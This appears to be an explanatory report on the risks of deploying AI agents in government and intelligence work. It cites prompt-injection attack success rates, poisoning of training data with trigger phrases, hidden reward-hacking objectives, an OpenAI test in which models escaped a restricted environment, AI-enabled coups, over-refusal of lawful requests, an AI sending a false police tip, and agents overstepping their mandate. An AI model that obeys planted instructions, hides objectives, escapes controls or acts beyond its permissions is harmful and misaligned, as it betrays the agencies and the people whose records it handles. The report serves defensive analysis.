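Newer models do better. In July 2026, Anthropic published results for 1,130 attacks from a later set of Gray Swan scenarios. An attacker with 15 attempts had a 2.0% chance of success against Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, 16.5% against Muse Spark, and 20.0% against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic was comparing its own product with its rivals', but its figure for a single attempt against Sol, 3.1%, is close to OpenAI's own. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) gives OpenAI's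 average as 3.77% for instructions hidden in outside material. For attacks made directly in the chat, OpenAI measured about 0.05%.

Anthropic also tested Opus 5 against attackers who refine their attempts. The table shows its results with extended thinking on, first for the model alone and then with extra safeguards.

| Setting | Scenarios | Attempts per scenario | Successful attempts: alone / with safeguards | Scenarios with at least one success: alone / with safeguards |
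|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code | 40 | 200 | 0.56% / 0.18% | 13 / 4 |
| Operating a graphical interface | 14 | 200 | 0.54% / 0.25% | 1 / 1 |
| Using a web browser | 129 | 10 | 3.70% / 0% | 11 / 0 |

The safeguards include software that checks incoming material for planted instructions before the model acts on it. In the browser test, a second program also blocked potentially dangerous tool calls. Attacks on Mythos 5, another Anthropic model, succeeded in 71 of the 129 browser scenarios without these safeguards and in none with both. This is good evidence that external safeguards can compensate for a model's weaknesses. Safeguards helped Claude Opus 4.6 much less in February. VentureBeat reported that, on a graphical interface, they reduced the chance of a breach within 200 attempts only from 78.6% to 57.1%.

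A score of zero successful attacks in such a test also depends on who was attacking. Kurakin and colleagues at Google DeepMind built 100 scenarios in which an attacker planted text to try to make a model use a tool unrelated to its task. The attacker was a group of sixteen AI agents that shared notes and had 320 attempts in all. When the agents were weaker Gemini models, Gemini 4 Argon resisted every attack in the first 150 attempts. When the agents were also Argon, they succeeded in 13 scenarios within 150 attempts and in 34 by the end. Attacks succeeded in 99 scenarios against each of three open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

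These figures probably overstate the danger in one respect. The researchers turned off Google's external defences, and most of the actions they asked for were harmless, so a model had less reason to refuse. In a smaller test with openly malicious goals and the defences on, a different attacker with 25 attempts succeeded against Gemini 3.6 Flash in 6 of 80 scenarios. But a harmful action in a government database can look harmless, as the search of the sister's bank records does.

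The choice of model makes a large difference in document work too. In a test on synthetic documents, *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026) found that planted instructions succeeded 10.7% of the time against Claude Sonnet 5 and 83.8% to 89.7% of the time against three small open-weight models. An agency that picked a small model because it can run on the agency's own isolated computers might gain privacy but lose much of the resistance to planted instructions.

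These rates don't show how often the fraud office's own agent would fail. A suspect cannot watch the agent react and try again 300 times, although a patient foreign intelligence service might practise on a similar model. But some attacks work even in the best results, and an agent may read thousands of documents in a week. An agency therefore needs barriers beyond the model's own resistance.

### What the restrictions do

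The most important of these barriers is least privilege, the rule that a user or program gets only the permissions its current task needs. When an investigator assigns the fraud agent a case, the office's software would issue a temporary credential that covers one year of one firm's accounts and expires when the job ends. The database would check the credential at every query and return an error if the agent requested the sister's records. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend limits of this kind on resources, operations and time, and they would bar agents from changing their own permissions. The office would first have to pay to connect its case files to its database, and the limits may slow an investigator who finds a new lead.

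Some agencies already apply part of this approach. MeriTalk (2026) reported that Rudolf Rojas, a security lead at the US Department of Agriculture, told a Washington conference on 21 October that he would not want to give an agent his own privileges. An employee's account covers everything in her job, and an agent usually needs only a small part of that. It is also a mistake to give an agent more access than the person instructing it has, because she can then use the agent to get what she could not get herself. The fraud office would avoid both problems by limiting the agent to records that the case requires and that the investigator may see.

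Read-only access prevents another group of accidents. A read-only agent cannot delete a file, change a record or approve a payment. With this restriction, Kiro could not have deleted the service it was supposed to upgrade. But the restriction would not prevent the query about the sister, because that query only reads data. An agent that can read secrets and send text outside can still leak them.

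Agencies can avoid that combination by dividing tasks between agents. In the fraud office, one agent could open the invoices and pass on only dates and amounts, in fixed fields. A second agent, with access to the bank records, would never see the invoice text, so a line hidden in an invoice could not reach it. The firm could still lie about the amounts, but investigators are used to dealing with false figures.

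David C relays a rule behind such designs that when a model processes material from someone, its privileges should fall to that person's level. A suspect has no right to search bank records, so an agent that has just read the suspect's invoice should have none either. A single agent would therefore lose the access it needs to continue after reading the first invoice, so the office would have to divide the job among several agents.

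Human approval is for serious actions, especially those that are hard to reverse. The six agencies give system resets, deletion of critical records and data leaving the network as examples. They want designers or operators, never the agent, to decide which actions need approval. In the fraud office, an officer might approve every outgoing email but not each of two hundred searches. The officer should see the actual message and its recipient, because an agent under an outsider's influence may describe its work misleadingly. Attackers in the Gray Swan competition usually had to make the agent give such a misleading description.

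Officials disagree about how much human approval is practical. At the October conference, Ajay Phogat of Customs and Border Protection said a human always has to be in the loop. Rojas doubted agencies had enough people left after staff cuts to keep someone involved at every step, and preferred restricted privileges with continuous monitoring.

Someone must also be able to stop the agent. Felipe Fernandez of Fortinet Federal, which sells security products, told the conference that the employees responsible for an agent need a "kill switch". He also recommended a gateway outside the model that monitors what goes in and out and can cut off access. Stopping an agent does not recall an email it has already sent, and the agent may finish before anyone notices a problem, so the joint guidance also recommends rules that automatically reduce an agent's permissions when it behaves unexpectedly.

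### Harm within the permissions

No permission setting can stop an agent from misusing access that its task needs. The fraud agent must read the firm's payments and write a summary. If it leaves out three suspicious payments, whether through its own error or because of an instruction in an invoice, permission controls have nothing to block. They also can't stop the agent Graves worries about, which reads every report and omits the ones that do not fit.

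The two largest prompt injection tests differ on this point. Kurakin and colleagues tried to make agents use tools they did not need. In one scenario, an agent booking a tutoring session also had a tool for recording health data, and the attack made it record some. Least privilege would have prevented this attack, because a tutoring agent does not need the health tool.

Dziemian and colleagues chose harmful actions close to the agent's normal work. An email assistant might mark a message about a contract deadline as read, so that its user misses the deadline. A coding agent told to fix a bug might add a hidden weakness to the software. An organisation could hardly remove permission to mark emails or change code without making these agents useless. An outsider who understands an agency's work would presumably prefer this kind of attack.

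Permissions also limit an agent only while the software enforces them. In a statement on 24 July, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) described an OpenAI test in which models found a previously unknown flaw in another company's software, used it to reach the internet from a restricted environment, and broke into the systems of the AI platform Hugging Face. OpenAI had deliberately run the test without safeguards that normally restrict such activity, but a model with these skills may still be able to do things its account does not allow. In response, the directorate recommended the same controls again, in overlapping layers so that a single flaw would not defeat them all.

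### Low-risk tasks and secret networks

Intelligence, defence and police work is rarely low-risk or non-sensitive. Taken literally, the joint guidance would rule out the fraud agent, which reads private bank records and may help decide whether someone faces prosecution. It would probably allow agents that draft routine paperwork from unclassified material.

The governments behind the guidance are already going further than its advice to keep to low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. The Pentagon has agreements for classified networks, and Army Cyber Command has agents on live networks. When NSA (2026) announced the guidance, it listed the five classes of risk, recommended deployment in stages and encouraged defence organisations to adopt the measures, but it did not repeat the advice about low-risk tasks.

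The guidance allows for this. Its introduction acknowledges that agents already support "mission-critical capabilities" in defence. Its conclusion advises organisations to begin with low-risk tasks, and for high-stakes actions it recommends agreement between several agents plus human approval. That recommendation would be pointless if agents never took such actions. In its July statement, the Australian Signals Directorate encouraged organisations to start with lower-risk uses and give agents more autonomy as their confidence grows. The most plausible reading is that the six agencies see low-risk work as a starting point and expect some organisations to move beyond it.

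On that reading, an agency can put agents on a secret network without ignoring the guidance, provided it tests them at each stage before giving them more access. Army Cyber Command describes such a process, but the public announcements about classified networks contain too little detail to judge whether those deployments follow one. The guidance recommends continuous evaluation to decide when to expand an agent's role but sets no pass mark, so each agency must decide whether, for example, a 2% chance of failure over 15 attempts is low enough for an agent that reads an adversary's documents.

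## The case that the danger lies with suppliers and officials

Some critics think the danger lies with the company that trained the model and the officials who give the agent its orders. Permission limits and staged testing help only if an agency can trust both. A supplier could deliver a model that fails its government customer at a bad moment, because of either an open policy or a hidden flaw. An official could use an obedient agent to run a search that human staff would have refused to run. Both arguments came up in 2026, when the Pentagon declared an American supplier a national security risk because of its limits on surveillance and weapons.

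### The limits in Anthropic's contract

Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out the undisputed facts in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Since March 2025, the Pentagon had used Claude Gov, a set of Anthropic models for national security work. The terms allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but always barred mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack people without a human decision.

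In autumn 2025, the Pentagon told Anthropic to replace its restrictions with a clause permitting "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude could not yet handle lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and that AI allows kinds of surveillance that existing law did not anticipate. Anthropic also warned that Claude might end up "collecting more information about U.S. persons than the user intended". That would be overstepping, like the fraud agent's query about the director's sister.

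The Pentagon objected mainly to a supplier having a say in its decisions. At a meeting on 24 February 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth told Anthropic that other suppliers "would never hold any veto power" over his department. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, later declared that Anthropic had offered exceptions to its limits only if officials called the company in real time to request them. A commander could reasonably refuse to depend on such a call during an operation.

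Hegseth set a deadline of 27 February. That afternoon, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant to keep dangerous suppliers out of sensitive systems. He made the designation formal on 3 March under two laws.

### What a supplier can do after delivery

Michael made the government's security case in a four-page memo. He wrote that Anthropic could "attempt to disable" Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. He also warned that the model might degrade as Anthropic introduced new data, or contain hidden biases or secret means of access.

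Anthropic answered that it could do nothing to a model once the government had it. According to evidence the government did not rebut, the company cannot view, alter or shut down a deployed Claude Gov model, and it cannot see the Pentagon's prompts. One safeguard records a risk score for each prompt, but Anthropic cannot read the scores and the safeguard cannot intervene. The model stays fixed until someone replaces it with a newly trained one. The two disputed limits were part of Anthropic's written usage policy, which the company had no technical way to enforce.

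The government then dropped the claim about access after delivery. Lin also recorded that the government had conceded Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. This leaves very little support for the scenario in which a company disables a weapon system from its headquarters, at least for models deployed the way Claude Gov was. An agency that uses a model through the supplier's own servers would be more exposed, since the supplier could change or withdraw the model.

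The government had a better argument about future models. At a hearing in May, Judge Gregory Katsas of the federal appeals court in Washington said that AI in three months would be "totally different from the AI of today", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). Courthouse News reported the Pentagon's concern that Anthropic could build in restrictions that the department could not monitor. An agency that needs regular replacements for its models depends on whoever trains them. However, the Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new Claude model before approving it, and Lin noted that the government did not explain in its record why those tests would miss a hidden bias. The tests might miss one, but a better test programme would address that problem for every supplier.

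### How the courts have ruled

The courts have reached opposite results under the two laws. On 27 August, Lin ruled that the designation was unlawful under the first, which covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system. She found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism and had denied it a fair hearing. Her reasons included Hegseth's threat to compel Anthropic's services as essential to national security, and Michael's message to Amodei, a day after the formal designation, that "we are very close here" on a contract. Lin stressed that the Pentagon remained free to choose another supplier.

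On 25 September, the Washington appeals court upheld the designation under the second law by two votes to one. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026) says the law covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product. The majority held that Anthropic could constrain the Pentagon's operations through training alone, even if it had no access afterwards. Associated Press' *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026) quotes Katsas as writing that the department "reasonably feared" Anthropic might design Claude not to perform tasks the department considered authorised and necessary. The majority did not require bad intent. *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026), from the conservative news site RedState, quotes Katsas as saying the company acted "with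 noble intentions".

The judges relied partly on past refusals. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), a law firm's analysis, reports that the majority cited Claude's refusal to answer researchers at one agency and Anthropic's assertion that a potential operation would violate its terms. Lin had interpreted both episodes differently. The researchers, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, were using the commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem. Amodei had confirmed to the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to Claude's use in the operation. Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she thought the second law also required malice.

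On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026) predicts in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court will probably agree, because it has reversed three major pro-government rulings since 2018. For now, Lin's permanent injunction blocks the first designation, but the second remains in force.

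The appeals ruling makes a supplier's training choices a security matter even when the supplier discloses them. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), a law firm's critical account, asks whether a cloud company that threatened to cut off a government customer over unpaid bills would also be a supply-chain risk. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* reports that seventeen former officials argue the ruling discourages developers from adding safeguards. Their brief supports Anthropic, but their concern also matters to agencies, because a supplier that expects punishment for an open restriction has less reason to tell its customer about one. An agency needs to know about a restriction before it can plan around it or decide to buy from someone else.

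### Hidden behaviour planted in training

A model learns its behaviour from the text it trains on and from the feedback its developers give it. Someone who can influence the text or the feedback may be able to teach the model to misbehave only when a particular cue appears, such as a phrase or a company's name. An outsider might try this by publishing doctored text that a developer later collects from the web. A developer's employee could do it more precisely, and an intelligence service might recruit that employee.

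Suppose someone trained the fraud agent to leave out suspicious payments whenever the building firm's parent company appeared in a file. The agent would find every suspicious payment in ordinary tests, but in the real case it would leave them out and write a summary that looked clean. Permission checks cannot catch this kind of omission.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, measured how much doctored text a poisoning attack needs. The researchers, from Britain's AI Security Institute, Anthropic and several universities and institutes, trained models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They added 100, 250 or 500 documents to the training text, meant to teach the models to produce gibberish after a chosen phrase. A hundred documents did not work reliably, but 250 did at every size, even though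 the largest model trained on more than 20 times as much ordinary text as the smallest. Those 250 documents were about 0.00016% of the largest model's training text. Many people had assumed that an attacker had to control a fixed share of the data, which would make large models much harder to corrupt.

However, the researchers chose gibberish, a simple behaviour that is easy to measure, and did not establish that 250 documents would be enough for a complex one, such as selective omission in a fraud report. Their largest model was also small compared with the leading commercial systems. An outside attacker would still have to get the documents past the developer's filters and hope that later training did not remove the effect. A developer's own staff would face fewer of these obstacles, so a supplier's internal security deserves at least as much attention as its data sources.

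Investigators can sometimes find a planted behaviour. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to exploit known errors in the system that scored its answers, and to conceal that it was doing so. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective. Three teams had access to its weights and training data, and they found the objective. The fourth team, which could only send the model questions and read its answers, did not find it.

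The result does not give a detection rate, because it comes from one model with one artificial objective, and the teams were looking for something wrong. One team's failure is also weak evidence that questioning a model cannot work. But customers are usually in the fourth team's position. An agency that wants a serious check for tampering should probably ask in its contract for access to the weights and training records, for its own specialists or an independent auditor with the right clearances.

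### How an obedient agent removes a check on officials

Officials who wanted to run a large unlawful programme have usually needed many people to carry it out. Suppose the head of the fraud office wants to find embarrassing debts among 3,000 people who signed a petition against the housing ministry. If each search took an hour, one investigator would need almost two working years. The head would more likely involve a dozen investigators, and any of them could refuse, call a lawyer or talk to a journalist. An AI agent with the same database access could finish the work over a weekend at one person's request.

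American law has long relied on this kind of friction. In a 2012 Supreme Court case about police use of GPS trackers, Justice Samuel Alito wrote that the greatest privacy protections had once been "neither constitutional nor statutory, but practical". Bankston and Soltani (2014) estimated in *Tiny Constables and the Cost of Surveillance* that following a suspect covertly with a team of cars cost about $275 an hour, compared with about $10 an hour for a GPS device used for one day. Kevin Bankston had previously worked as a lawyer for several civil liberties groups, including the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and the Center for Democracy and Technology, both of which later supported Anthropic in the appeals court (ACLU and Center for Democracy and Technology, *Unopposed Motion of the American Civil Liberties Union*, 2026). A GPS device makes it cheaper to follow a person, and an agent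 also makes it cheaper to read what a search finds, which used to require people who could object.

Objections from officials have mattered in the past. In 1972, President Nixon's counsel, John Dean, gave the head of the US tax agency, Johnnie Walters, a list of the president's political opponents to investigate. Walters took the list to the treasury secretary, who told him to do nothing, and Walters locked it in a safe.

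*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) applies this argument to the seizure of a whole state. A coup needs soldiers and officials to cooperate, and some attempts have failed because they refused. The paper argues that leaders could do without this cooperation if AI systems replaced enough staff and obeyed only the people at the top. It also warns that a small group at a developer could plant "secret loyalties" in models that the military later adopts. That would combine the supplier's power over training with an official's power over the state.

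The coup scenario assumes AI far more capable and more widely deployed than the agents that agencies have described, but the unlawful search requires only an agent with broad database access and an official willing to misuse it. Officials have misused databases for personal and political reasons without any AI.

But human staff are an unreliable check. Many FBI agents cooperated in COINTELPRO, the bureau's secret campaign against political groups from 1956 to 1971, and it became public only after activists burgled an FBI office and took the files. An AI agent's searches may also leave a fuller record than a conversation between colleagues, though that record helps only if someone outside the official's control can read it.

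### Who decides whether an order is lawful

*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes replacing the lost check with agents designed to refuse illegal orders. In high-stakes settings such as government, these agents would rigorously obey a broad set of laws, including core parts of constitutional and criminal law. Within those limits, they would remain loyal to whoever gives them work. The alternative, which the paper calls an "AI henchman", is loyal but willing to break the law. The paper argues that law-following agents are feasible because current models can read and reason about laws in ordinary language, so nobody would have to translate each statute into computer code.

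The main reply is that nobody elected the model or the company that trained it. Trump wrote in his February 2026 statement that decisions about how the military fights belong to the commander-in-chief and the leaders he appoints. Writing for the America First Policy Institute, a conservative think tank, Thayer (2026) makes a narrower argument in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to a supplier that "reserves control over lawful military uses" of a critical system.

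A model may also refuse a lawful request because it lacks the relevant facts. The fraud agent might refuse to access an account because the case file contains no court order, even though a judge had signed a sealed one that morning. If a human investigator refused, a manager could give the case to someone else, but if every copy of the model made the same mistake, hundreds of lawful investigations could stop at once.

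The two sides disagree less than they appear to, because the Pentagon asked for all lawful uses and never claimed a right to unlawful ones. Anthropic's two limits could rule out some lawful uses, so the case for law-following AI only partly supports them. That case supports an agent's refusal to search the petitioners' accounts, where the agent would be enforcing a limit that the state set for itself, but it does not settle whether a supplier may add its own limits.

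People still dispute who should decide doubtful cases before a court has ruled. Military law offers a workable standard. Under the US Manual for Courts-Martial, service members must presume that an order is lawful unless it is patently illegal, such as an order to commit a crime. An agent held to that standard would follow a lawyer's reasonable reading of an unclear surveillance statute but would refuse to search the petitioners' accounts for blackmail material. It would miss some unlawful orders, especially those that officials disguised as routine work. But a model that refused every arguable order would soon be useless to the agency, and officials would probably replace it with one that never refused.

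### Refusing, raising a concern and contacting outsiders

An agent that resists an order oversteps only if it then acts outside its mandate. When the investigator asks the fraud agent for her own tenant's bank records, the agent stays within its mandate by refusing, because the search is outside it. If the tenant had been a suspect in her case, refusing would be a mistake, perhaps a serious one, but it would not be an overstep, because the agent would have taken no action. The agency could correct the instructions or have a person run the search.

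This holds only if the agent refuses openly. If it falsely reports that the tenant has no accounts, or secretly does the work badly, it has deceived the agency and exceeded its mandate. An agent that stops halfway through repairing a network may also cause more damage than one that declined at the start, so it should object before it begins or leave the system in a safe state.

The agent needs authority even to raise the matter inside the agency. An agency could grant it by giving the agent a fixed form and a named recipient. A report about the investigator could go to her supervisor, and a report about the head of the office to an inspector general, the independent official who investigates misconduct within an American agency. Without such a rule, the agency would find it hard to decide whether the agent did its duty or sent confidential material to someone who had no reason to see it.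 The agency would also need enough staff to read the reports and filter out false alarms.

Contacting the police, a newspaper or a member of Congress is different because the agent would be sending information outside the agency. To explain its suspicion about the tenant, it might have to disclose the bank records it had refused to open for the investigator. American law protects intelligence employees and contractors who report concerns to the congressional intelligence committees through an inspector general, but it does not authorise software to do so.

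The agent may also be wrong. Law360's *Anthropic Says Claude Gave False Murder Tip To Philly Cops* reports Anthropic's disclosure that Claude submitted a false tip about an unsolved homicide to the Philadelphia police. In tests, some models have contacted outsiders about suspected wrongdoing. A false tip from an agent inside an investigations office would look much more credible and could lead to a search of an innocent person. Someone who wanted to expose a case file could also plant fake evidence of a crime and wait for the agent to report it.

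The argument for letting an agent report to outsiders is that internal channels fail when the people who run them are corrupt. If the head of the fraud office and the inspector general both wanted the petitioners searched, an internal report would achieve nothing. But if the agent refused to do the search, they would again need human staff, who could object. Those staff, or an outside auditor with access to the action log, would be better placed than the agent to go to Congress, because they can check the facts and answer questions about them. An agency should therefore treat unsanctioned contact with outsiders as overstepping, even when the agent's suspicion turns out to be right.

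Agencies could write these rules into their contracts. An agency that wants its agents to refuse clearly illegal orders should ask for that behaviour and test for it before deployment. Under the appeals court's current reading of the law, a supplier that decides on its own to train agents to refuse such orders risks a designation if the Pentagon considers the refused work lawful and necessary.

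## The case for moving fast, and what restrictions cost

Permission limits, human approval and staged testing all take time and staff. Officials who want to deploy AI agents quickly argue that waiting is also risky, because work the agents could have done stays undone while rivals advance. Without claiming that agents are safe, these officials think an agency can correct most mistakes as it finds them, and that years of delay are harder to make up.

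### Why officials see delay as the greater risk

CIA Director John Ratcliffe argued for moving fast in a speech to technology suppliers and officials on 30 June 2026. He said the CIA would "take smart risks, experiment, and course correct as we go" because no approach to new technology is risk-free. He said the agency once needed up to 24 months to buy a new technology for all its staff, and then at least nine more for a security assessment (Ratcliffe, 2026, *Director Ratcliffe Delivers Remarks at Amazon Web Services Summit*). A language model that went through that process would be nearly three years old before an officer could use it. The CIA now aims to complete most purchases within six months.

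The Pentagon has made the same view policy. In a Department of War (2026) strategy memo issued on 9 January, Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He ordered staff to deploy new models within 30 days of their public release and to track adoption rates. He also created a Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by statute. A naval strategy has since adopted Hegseth's trade-off between speed and alignment, according to The Decoder's *The Pentagon's new AI playbook treats slow adoption as a bigger risk*.

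One of Hegseth's orders conflicts with least privilege, under which whoever wants data has to justify having it. The order requires any office that refuses a data request from the department's chief AI office to justify the refusal within seven days, but it sets no deadline for the requester. The memo still requires a valid purpose and compliance with security guidelines.

The case for speed rests on three premises. The first is that agencies collect more than their analysts can read. Semafor reported that CIA Deputy Director Michael Ellis expects AI to speed up analysis of what the agency's officers and their tools gather. His expectation is plausible, and it partly answers Graves's worry about agents that leave reports out. If nobody reads the five reports about fuel trucks until after the missile test, the analyst is no better off than if an agent had omitted them.

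The second premise is that rivals are adopting AI too. Ellis called AI vital to keeping an intelligence lead over China, and Defense One reported that the CIA has doubled its reporting on foreign technology. FPRI's *The US AI Acceleration Plan vs China's Diffusion Model* (2026) describes how China uses state-directed projects, competitions and procurement to turn civilian AI into military capability. But Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said in November that China was six months to a year behind in AI development (Hindustan Times, *U.S. Was Unprepared for Drone Warfare, Pentagon’s Emil Michael Says*). If he is right, a three-year purchasing process could use up the whole lead, but a few weeks of testing would use up little of it. Competition with China is a much better argument for faster purchasing than for skipping tests.

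This premise is strongest in cyber defence, because attackers can use AI whatever the defenders decide. The Vanguard USA reported that Brandon Pugh, the Army's principal cyber adviser, asked how the Army could respond to "thousands of autonomous attacks". No team of people could respond to that many one by one. The fraud office faces no comparable pressure, because it can still check a building firm's invoices next week.

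The third premise is that people also make mistakes, leak and overstep. Jack Teixeira, an American airman with a top-secret clearance, posted classified documents in an online chat group. FBI staff improperly searched a foreign-intelligence database more than 278,000 times, according to a surveillance court opinion the US government released in 2023. It is therefore fair to compare an agent with the staff who would otherwise do the work. To do so, an agency would need to know how often its agents and its staff each overstep per thousand searches. Advocates of speed have no better figure for deployed agents than Pistillo and colleagues had.

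Ratcliffe's plan to correct course later works for some errors, such as an agent missing three payments, because the fraud office can reopen the case. It doesn't work if an agent reveals an informant's name, because no later correction will protect him. The plan also depends on someone noticing the error, which is least likely with a query like the one on the sister's account.

### What agencies have gained so far

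The largest claimed gains come from officials describing their own programmes. Captain Ryan Hetrick, who leads the Pentagon's generative AI task force, said an agent his team built with soldiers of the 101st Airborne Division cut a cyber workflow from 100 hours to 15, MeriTalk reported. At the State Department, Gray Barrett estimated that an internal chatbot saves staff an average of about two hours a week. These figures may be accurate, but they measure only time, and an agency also needs to know whether the faster work was as good.

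User numbers are even weaker evidence. People may have joined GenAI.mil because it helps them or because their commanders wanted higher adoption. Hegseth's memo did order measures of "mission impact" as well as usage, and it set a July deadline for the first demonstrations of the Pentagon's main AI projects. The department missed that deadline and by mid-August had not reported the projects' status, according to *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026).

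British departments have published fuller evaluations. In late 2024, the Government Digital Service gave 20,000 civil servants Microsoft's Copilot, an AI assistant for office work. Its *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025) reports that users estimated they saved an average of 26 minutes a day. The Department for Business and Trade ran a smaller trial around the same time and also observed people working. Copilot users summarised reports faster and better than colleagues without it, but analysed spreadsheet data more slowly and less accurately. The department found no robust evidence that the time saved had raised productivity. Both trials tested an assistant that is now two years old and was not an agent. Current agents may do much better, but the time they save users won't necessarily increase a department's output.

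### Links that narrow access can hide

A restriction does the most harm when it blocks something the agency exists to find. Suppose the fraud office limits its agent to the building firm's accounts. The firm's unidentified subcontractor also appears in a colleague's case, where it billed the education ministry for school repairs that never happened. The restricted agent reports three suspicious payments but misses the connection between the cases, which an agent with access to both files could find in seconds.

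This has happened to human investigators. CIA officers learned in January 2000 that Khalid al-Mihdhar, a member of al-Qaeda, had an American visa, but the FBI did not start looking for him until late August 2001. An FBI analyst then kept a criminal investigator out of the search because she misunderstood the rules that separated intelligence work from criminal cases. Al-Mihdhar was one of the hijackers on 11 September. After the attacks, American agencies widened access to each other's files. In 2010 Chelsea Manning, an army intelligence analyst, copied about 250,000 diplomatic cables from a network open to a very large number of users.

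An agency can keep some of the benefit of broad access without most of the exposure. It could let the agent check whether a name or account number appears in other cases and receive only a yes or no. After a yes, an officer would request the file and give a reason. European police forces already compare DNA profiles and fingerprints across borders in roughly this way. The method finds exact matches but would miss links that depend on reading both files, such as two firms using the same odd phrase in their invoices.

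*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) measures how much restrictions reduce the number of tasks an agent completes. The paper's system, CaMeL, plans each task from the user's request alone, so that text in a document cannot add steps. Before each tool call, it checks where data may go. On a set of simulated office, banking and travel tasks, an agent completed 77% with these protections and 84% without them. If the same gap held in the fraud office, staff would have to finish about 70 more tasks in every thousand. That is a modest loss for strong protection against planted instructions. But the loss could be larger in investigations, because investigators often know less in advance about what the agent will need than someone booking a trip does.

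Read-only access has a different drawback because staff must carry out whatever the agent recommends. In the fraud office, this might mean correcting forty addresses by hand. On a network under attack, a read-only agent might detect an intruder at three in the morning and have to wait for someone to respond. The Army hopes Project Griffin will remove that delay. Pugh said the Army's existing monitoring system detects malicious activity about 90% of the time. But an agent that acts on detections will also act on false alarms. An agency could start by letting the agent take only actions that are urgent and easy to undo, such as disconnecting one laptop, and leave the rest to staff.

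### What approval costs in staff time

Human approval can take more staff time than any other restriction. If an agent makes 2,000 tool calls a day and an officer needs two minutes to approve each one, approving them all takes about 67 hours, or the full working day of more than eight people. Approving only the most serious 5% takes about 3.3 hours. The table also includes a ten-minute check, which is probably closer to the time an officer would need to compare a search with the case file.

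| Calls that need approval | Calls reviewed per day | Staff hours at 2 minutes each | Staff hours at 10 minutes each | Calls nobody reviews beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every call | 2,000 | 66.7 | 333 | 0 |
| The most serious 5% | 100 | 3.3 | 16.7 | 1,900 |

By Hetrick's figures, the cyber workflow fell from 100 hours to 15. If it had involved 2,000 tool calls, spending two minutes approving each one would have taken about 67 of the 85 hours saved. Approving only the most serious 5% would have taken about 3 hours.

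The agent may also have to stop while it waits. If each of the 100 requests sits in an officer's inbox for 15 minutes, and the agent can do nothing else in the meantime, it waits 25 hours in total. A day's work would then take more than a day, even though the officer spent only 3.3 hours on the requests.

The saving from selective approval depends on someone choosing the right 5%. The fraud office would probably require approval for outgoing emails, deletions and changes to records. The search of the sister's accounts and the search that opens a file holding a planted instruction would both be among the other 1,900, because they look like every other search. The office could also require approval for every search about a new person, but the software would then need a record of who is already part of the case.

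The FBI offers an example of approval at scale. In 2021, after the improper searches, it began to require a lawyer's approval for large batches of searches in its foreign-intelligence data, and it changed its software so that staff had to opt in to searching those data. Searches for information about Americans fell by more than 90% the next year, although one huge batch in 2021 accounts for part of the drop. The controls clearly changed behaviour, but it is much harder to establish how many of the searches they prevented would have produced a useful lead.

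Approval also protects an agency only if the officer reads the request. Anthropic reported in March 2026 that users of Claude Code, its programming agent, approve 93% of permission requests. Most of those requests were presumably harmless, so the figure does not prove carelessness, but Anthropic warned that people stop paying attention after seeing enough of them. In medicine, *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (van der Sijs et al., 2006) reviewed earlier research and found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of the safety alerts on their prescriptions. Many alerts were irrelevant, which taught doctors to dismiss later ones.

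An official may be even more inclined to accept a request that looks like expert work. Kane and Chaudhry warn that a model's fluent recommendations, with precise coordinates and ranked targets, encourage people to defer to them too much. So requiring approval for fewer actions may be safer as well as cheaper. An agency can also test its reviewers by slipping in a few requests that they ought to refuse, much as airports add fake images of weapons to baggage scans.

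### Who is left to approve

At the Washington conference on 21 October, Agriculture Department security lead Rudolf Rojas called keeping a human in the loop "untenable" because he doubts that agencies have enough staff left for constant review (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*). He would let agents run without a person only where an agency has analysed its networks, manages risk well and keeps a buffer zone between its internal systems and the outside. He said his own department meets those conditions.

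Ajay Phogat of Customs and Border Protection wants a human always in the loop. He compared deploying AI to giving a child a gun, where the adult remains responsible for what happens. His agency holds law enforcement records, and he wants to prevent them from leaving its networks through AI use. A mistake at the agency could lead officers to detain the wrong person, so he has good reason to accept a slower process.

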